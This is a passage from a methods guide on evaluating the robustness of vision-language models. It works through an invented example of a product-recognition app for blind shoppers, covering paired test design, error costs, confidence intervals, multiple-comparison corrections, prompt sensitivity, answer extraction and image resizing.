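| Effective robustness | +8.5 points | −5.7 points | Does the model beat the prediction from its standard score? | Depends on the reference models and standard set, and can rise while accuracy falls |
| Worst case | – | – | How accurate is the model under the most harmful condition tested? | Looks worse as researchers test more conditions, partly through bad luck |
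| Rank correlation | – | – | Does the standard ranking carry over? | Ignores the size of the drop, and is unstable with few models or nearly equal scores |

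## Designing an evaluation, with a worked example

Which of these measures to report depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. Suppose a supermarket chain has an app that tells shoppers, many of them blind, which product they are holding. The shopper takes a photograph, a generative VLM names the product, and the app reads the name aloud. The app and all its figures are invented.

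### The decision and the cost of errors

The chain is deciding whether to replace the app's current model with a newer one. Before testing, the team writes down a rule that it will switch if the new model names the right product in at least 85% of readable photographs overall and in at least 70% under every common condition. The rule has to come first because it's easy to find some measure on which a favourite model looks good once the results are in. The rule uses absolute accuracy rather than effective robustness here because shoppers gain nothing from a model that beats its predicted score but still misnames their food.

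The task in the test should match the task in the app. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but shoppers don't give the app four options to choose from, and the choice of options affects the score. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10–15% when random wrong options were replaced with classes that a classifier often confuses with the right one. The team designing the test therefore asks for a free answer and counts it as correct if it gives the brand, product and variety.

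Errors should also be weighted by how much trouble they cause the shopper. In this example, a request for another photograph carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong product name carries a penalty of 20. On 600 packets without a price sticker, the new model fails 60 times, with 48 requests and 12 wrong names, for a total penalty of 288. On the same packets with a misleading sticker, it fails 108 times, with 72 requests and 36 wrong names, for a total of 792. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, but the penalty nearly triples. A high penalty for wrong names is reasonable because users often can't catch them. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which blind participants noticed only half of a prototype's mistakes about common foods, even after repeated attempts.

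### Conditions and items

To find out what makes real photographs difficult, the team draws 1,000 at random from the app's logs and sorts the readable ones by their main difficulty. If it started from complaints instead, it would mostly collect the current model's failures, and the new model would have an unfair advantage. The shares below are invented.

| Main difficulty | Share | Source of test items | Matched version |
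|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Staged | – |
| Price sticker with other words | 15% | Staged | Same packet without the sticker |
| Glare | 12% | Staged | Same packet with the lamp off |
| Odd angle | 8% | Staged on a turntable | Same packet facing the camera |
| Look-alike packet | 5% | Found on the shelves | None |

Staged photographs suit the first four rows because the team has the packets and can change one thing at a time. With the camera fixed to a stand, the team photographs each packet plain, then with the sticker, and then with a blank sticker. The blank sticker shows how much of the loss in accuracy comes from covering part of the packet. Westerhoff and colleagues also included this control in their sticky-note photographs. Look-alikes are difficult because of the packet's own design, so there is no clean version to photograph. The team can instead photograph both products and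 give credit only if the model names both correctly.

Degraded copies are best for damage that software causes, such as the compression the app applies before sending a photograph. The team could use generated images to think of unusual scenes, but would then stage those scenes with real packets.

Sorting by main difficulty is crude, because users' photographs often have several faults at once. The team should stage the common combinations too, such as a sticker under glare. It should also include packages of different shapes, since Garg and colleagues found that the rounded labels on cans made products harder for models to identify.

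If the team uses a CLIP model to find look-alikes, it should leave that model out of any ranking on those items and flag generative VLMs that use it as their image encoder.

### Checking the items with people

People who didn't help collect the photographs should now answer the same question as the model, from the same image file. The team needs to decide how many of them must answer correctly for a photograph to be kept. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of naming the product in a badly lit photograph. The photograph passes 25% of the time if two people check it and both must be right, and about 19% of the time if at least four out of five must be right. A clear photograph, which each person gets right 95% of the time, passes the two-person check about 90% of the time and the five-person check about 98%. The five-person rule therefore removes more bad photographs and keeps more good ones.

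If people fail on either version, the team drops the whole pair. A new group then answers the remaining items to provide the human score. The first group's score would be too high because the team kept only the items that group got right.

Human checks can also correct the answer key. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs, and the original label was not among the new ones for about 14% of them. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.40% to 82.36%, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. The gap between the two shrank from almost 14 points to under 8. (The new scoring is also more lenient, because it accepts any of several labels and counts every answer as right for the 4.3% of photographs that have no valid label.)

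Processed images need a check as well. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of image resolution, examined samples of its resized images. Ordinary enlargement rarely changed anything relevant to the task, but software that sharpens images by estimating missing detail added false textures, so the study excluded that method.

The supermarket team can keep photographs that people can't read for a separate test where the right response is to ask for another picture. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which only 46% of 265 photographs of medicine packages were legible.

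### Guessing, leaks and new packets

The team also runs a blind baseline. If 5% of the items show the chain's best-selling milk, a model that always names that milk gets 5% right.

The team keeps the 600 pairs private and publishes 100 others made in the same way so that outsiders can judge their quality. Testing a closed model through an online service sends the photographs to the company that runs it, so the contract should forbid training on them.

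Packaging changes, so every quarter the team replaces 150 pairs with pairs made from new products, much as *NaturalBench* proposes adding questions from new sources. The team should then test both the old and the new model on the old and the new pairs. If both models score lower on the new pairs, those pairs are probably harder. If the team only compared last year's score on the old set with this year's score on the new one, it couldn't tell whether a drop came from a harder test or a worse model.

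### How certain is the drop?

These are the invented results for the price stickers.

| | Right with sticker | Wrong with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Right without sticker | 468 | 72 |
| Wrong without sticker | 24 | 36 |

The model gets 540 of 600 right without the sticker (90%) and 492 with it (82%), so the accuracy drop is 8 points. Another 600 packets would give a slightly different drop. The standard error estimates how much the drop typically varies between samples of this size.

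Let $b=72$ be the number of pairs that the model gets right only when clean, $c=24$ the number right only with the sticker, and $n=600$. Then the drop $d$ and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}=0.08,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\right)}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16-0.0064}{600}}=0.016.$$

The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.9 to 11.1 points. This is the formula for paired differences recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), simplified for answers that are either right or wrong.

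If the team had photographed one set of 600 packets with stickers and a different set without, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{600}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{600}}=0.020,$$

and the interval would widen to about 4.1 to 11.9 points. To match the precision of the 600 pairs, it would need about 930 packets in each set. Pairing helps because a packet that is hard without a sticker tends to be hard with one too, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty.

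McNemar's test asks whether the sticker has any effect at all. It uses only the 96 pairs in which the result changed. If the sticker made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so we'd expect about 48 each way. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{48^2}{96}=24.$$

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance, and a value of 24 about once in a million. With only a handful of changed pairs, the team should use exact coin-flip probabilities instead. The test doesn't measure the size of the drop, so the interval is still needed. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) used a paired test to compare whether a model was right before and after a question was reworded.

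### How many pairs?

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For matched pairs with one answer each, it becomes

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest drop worth detecting and $q$ is the share of pairs whose result changes. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size $\delta$. With $q=0.16$, the 600 pairs can detect a drop of about 4.5 points. Detecting 3 points would take nearly 1,400 pairs.

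The team doesn't know $q$ before the test but can estimate it from a pilot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models, based on many model pairs. The variance of the difference on each question is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. With $p=0.82$ and 600 items, the standard error would be 1.6 points, about the same as in the sticker example.

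Asking each question several times also helps. The model got 24 packets right only with a misleading sticker, and some of these gains are probably due to its answers varying from one attempt to the next. Such random variation would produce about as many losses as gains. If it accounts for all 24 gains and 24 of the losses, averaging many attempts would leave the drop at 8 points but reduce the standard error from 1.6 to about 1.1. Wang gives a real example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference between two models tested on separate question sets has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

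Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero makes its answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A zero temperature changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions. The test should use the app's own setting.

### When pairs are not independent

These formulas assume 600 different products. If the team photographed 150 products four times each, its errors would come in clumps, because a model that can't read one photograph of a jar will probably fail on the others. With $m$ photographs per product and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

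$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

For $m=4$ and $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 1.9. The standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points, and the interval becomes 3.7 to 12.3.

Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test, DROP, but raised it by only about 10% on another, RACE-H. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small, which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. One remedy is to resample whole products, with all their photographs, and recalculate the drop each time. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, works from a table of individual items, which is another reason to save every answer.

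### Testing many conditions

When a condition has no effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests of such conditions, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^4$, or 19%. With the 133 settings in *VLM-RobustBench*, we'd expect six or seven false alarms if none had an effect.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, so with four conditions, each needs a p-value below 0.0125. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the condition has no effect. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. Suppose the team tests creased, wet, torn and half-empty packets and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.02 and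 0.03. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but all four are under Holm's.

The intervals also need widening. For four comparisons, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.50, and the interval for the sticker drop becomes 4.0 to 12.0 points. The sticker result remains clearly significant under either correction.

### From conditions to shoppers

Suppose the new model gets 90% right on plain packets, 82% with stickers, 85% with glare, 80% at odd angles and 62% on look-alikes. If $w_k$ is the share of condition $k$ in the logs and $a_k$ the accuracy under it, the expected accuracy is

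$$\sum_k w_k a_k=0.60\times90+0.15\times82+0.12\times85+0.08\times80+0.05\times62=86.0\%.$$

A plain average of the five accuracies would be 79.8%, because it gives look-alikes the same weight as ordinary packets.

With 600 photographs per condition, the 95% interval for the expected accuracy is about 84% to 88%, so the team can't be confident that the model meets the 85% requirement. Pairing makes this estimate less precise because the same 600 packets appear in four of the five conditions. An unusually easy selection raises all four accuracies at once, and averaging them doesn't cancel that error the way subtracting one from another would.

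A random sample of logged photographs is a useful check. If the model gets only 78% of them right, the staged photographs must be easier than real ones, or the sorting missed something important.

The expected accuracy also depends on the mix of photographs. In a shop where look-alikes make up 15% of them and plain packets 50%, it falls to 83.2%. A large drop in a rare condition also hardly changes it. If accuracy on look-alikes fell from 62% to 42%, the expected accuracy under the original mix would fall by only one point, although a shopper who often buys those products would get the wrong answer for them most of the time. The team therefore reports the worst condition beside the average. At 62%, with an interval of about 58% to 66%, look-alikes clearly fail the 70% requirement. Under its own rule, the team can't switch models yet, though it might consider asking shoppers to scan the barcode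 on those packets.

When a test has many conditions, the worst result is a poor guide to the rest. Saxena and colleagues also count the settings that lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B have similar worst drops (26.3 and 30.5 points), but 5 of the 133 settings exceed the one-tenth threshold for Qwen3-VL-4B and 13 do for InternVL3.5-4B.

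### Prompt wording

A model's score can also change with the wording of the prompt. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tried up to 61 prompts on ten models and found accuracy shifts of up to 15%. Some of the prompts are deliberately strange, such as telling the model to act as a careless student, so ordinary rewording should usually matter less. But the choice of prompt can still change how models rank. On MMMU-Pro, with the simplest prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58.3% and GPT-4o scored 53.5%. When scores were averaged across the prompts, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, 57.8% to 57.0%.

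A badly chosen instruction can ruin a test. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which models rate the emotions on a face. When the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions per face, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with experts no better than chance (−0.001 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Its agreement was 0.432 with another prompt that included worked examples and didn't fix the number of emotions.

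Contrastive encoders are sensitive to wording too. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026) used CLIP to pick the object that matched a phrase in 263 photographs. Given six similar phrases, including "a person" and "a human", CLIP picked an average of 2.11 different objects per photograph.

The obvious prompt to test with is the one the shopping app will use. If the team compares several models, it should try a few sensible prompts on separate pilot photographs and give every model the same amount of tuning.

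### Answer extraction

Scoring software has to find the answer in the model's reply. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from text-only arithmetic problems. Three rules for extracting the answer, applied to the same saved replies from one model, gave accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

Kisel and colleagues found a similar problem with images. They gave generative VLMs all 1,000 ImageNet class names and asked them to choose one, but the models sometimes replied with a name that wasn't on the list. The table shows percentage accuracy when such replies count as wrong, and when software replaces them with the class closest in meaning.

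| Model | Counted as wrong | Replaced by nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40 | 52.66 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86 | 66.74 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14 | 64.31 |
| GPT-4o | 75.40 | 76.40 |

The replacement adds 9 points to LLaVA-OneVision's score and puts Qwen3-VL ahead of InternVL3.5. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), which tests image generators, changing the model that interprets their saved outputs also changed scores and rankings.

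The evaluation needs a rule for scoring unreadable replies. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) excludes them, which removed 333 of 500 replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one test, mostly because the model repeated a single token endlessly. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) counts them as wrong. If a model got 142 of the remaining 167 right (an invented figure), its accuracy would be 85% under the first rule and 28% under the second. Excluding them makes sense for a study of how models use images, but a shopper who hears gibberish gets no help, so the app's test should count it as a failure. Under either rule, the report should include the share of readable replies. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test, that share averaged 99.33% for closed models but was 77.14% for Llama-4-Maverick.

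Some studies measure the probability a model assigns to an answer instead of reading the text it writes. Hallmen and colleagues asked eleven models a yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes". Average agreement with an expert rose from 0.425 with written ratings to 0.553, passing the 0.468 agreement between two experts. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time and half from using the probability. Measuring probabilities is a good way to find out what a model can distinguish, but it would overstate how well the app works, because shoppers only hear the words.

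Whatever the rule, people should check a sample. Ismithdeen and colleagues compared their software's choices with human readings of two models' replies and found 99.7% and 99.3% agreement.

### Image resizing

Many generative VLMs split an image into tiles, or into a grid that depends on its size, so a small change in size can alter how the model processes the whole image. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, changed the height or width of images by one pixel. Across seven models and four question sets, answers switched between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the change altered the tile or grid layout than when a similar change left it the same.

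Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors that a different layout would have corrected. In 59.3% of them, the model could still read the relevant text when told what to read, so the information was often still available to it.

Layout differences can distort comparisons between matched pairs. If cropping gives the sticker photographs a different layout from the clean ones, and an additional 5.6% of the results change at random, the standard error of the drop in accuracy with stickers rises from 1.6 to about 1.9 points. The measured drop could also be wrong, since layout can affect accuracy. One model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, was 5.7 points more accurate with the layout that had more tiles. The team should therefore save both versions at the same pixel size and send them through the app's own resizing step. It could also repeat the test at a few other sizes, as *Res-Bench* (2025) does with 12 resolutions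 from 112 to 1,344 pixels.

### What to report

- The decision, and the rule that the team fixed before testing
- The task, what counts as a correct answer, and the cost of each kind of error
- The conditions, how often each occurs in use, and the source of that estimate
- How the team obtained the items for each condition, and which have matched versions
- Any model that helped to choose the items, and which tested models are related to it
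- How many people checked each item, the rule for keeping it, and the number dropped
- The score of a separate group of people on the final items
- The blind baseline, with its exact prompt
- Each model's exact version, the test date, the temperature and the number of attempts per item
- The full prompt, how the team chose it, and the range of scores across other reasonable prompts
- The extraction rule, the share of unreadable replies, how these count, and the result of a human check
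- Image size and format as sent to the model, and any cropping, padding or compression
- For each condition, the number of pairs and all four counts (both right, right only when clean, right only under stress, both wrong)
- The accuracy drop with its 95% interval, and whether the interval allows for repeated products or scenes
- The number of conditions tested, including those with no effect, and the correction used
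- Expected accuracy with its weights, and beside it the accuracy under the worst condition
- Which items are public, which are private, and when the team last replaced any
- Every individual answer for the public items, so that others can rescore them
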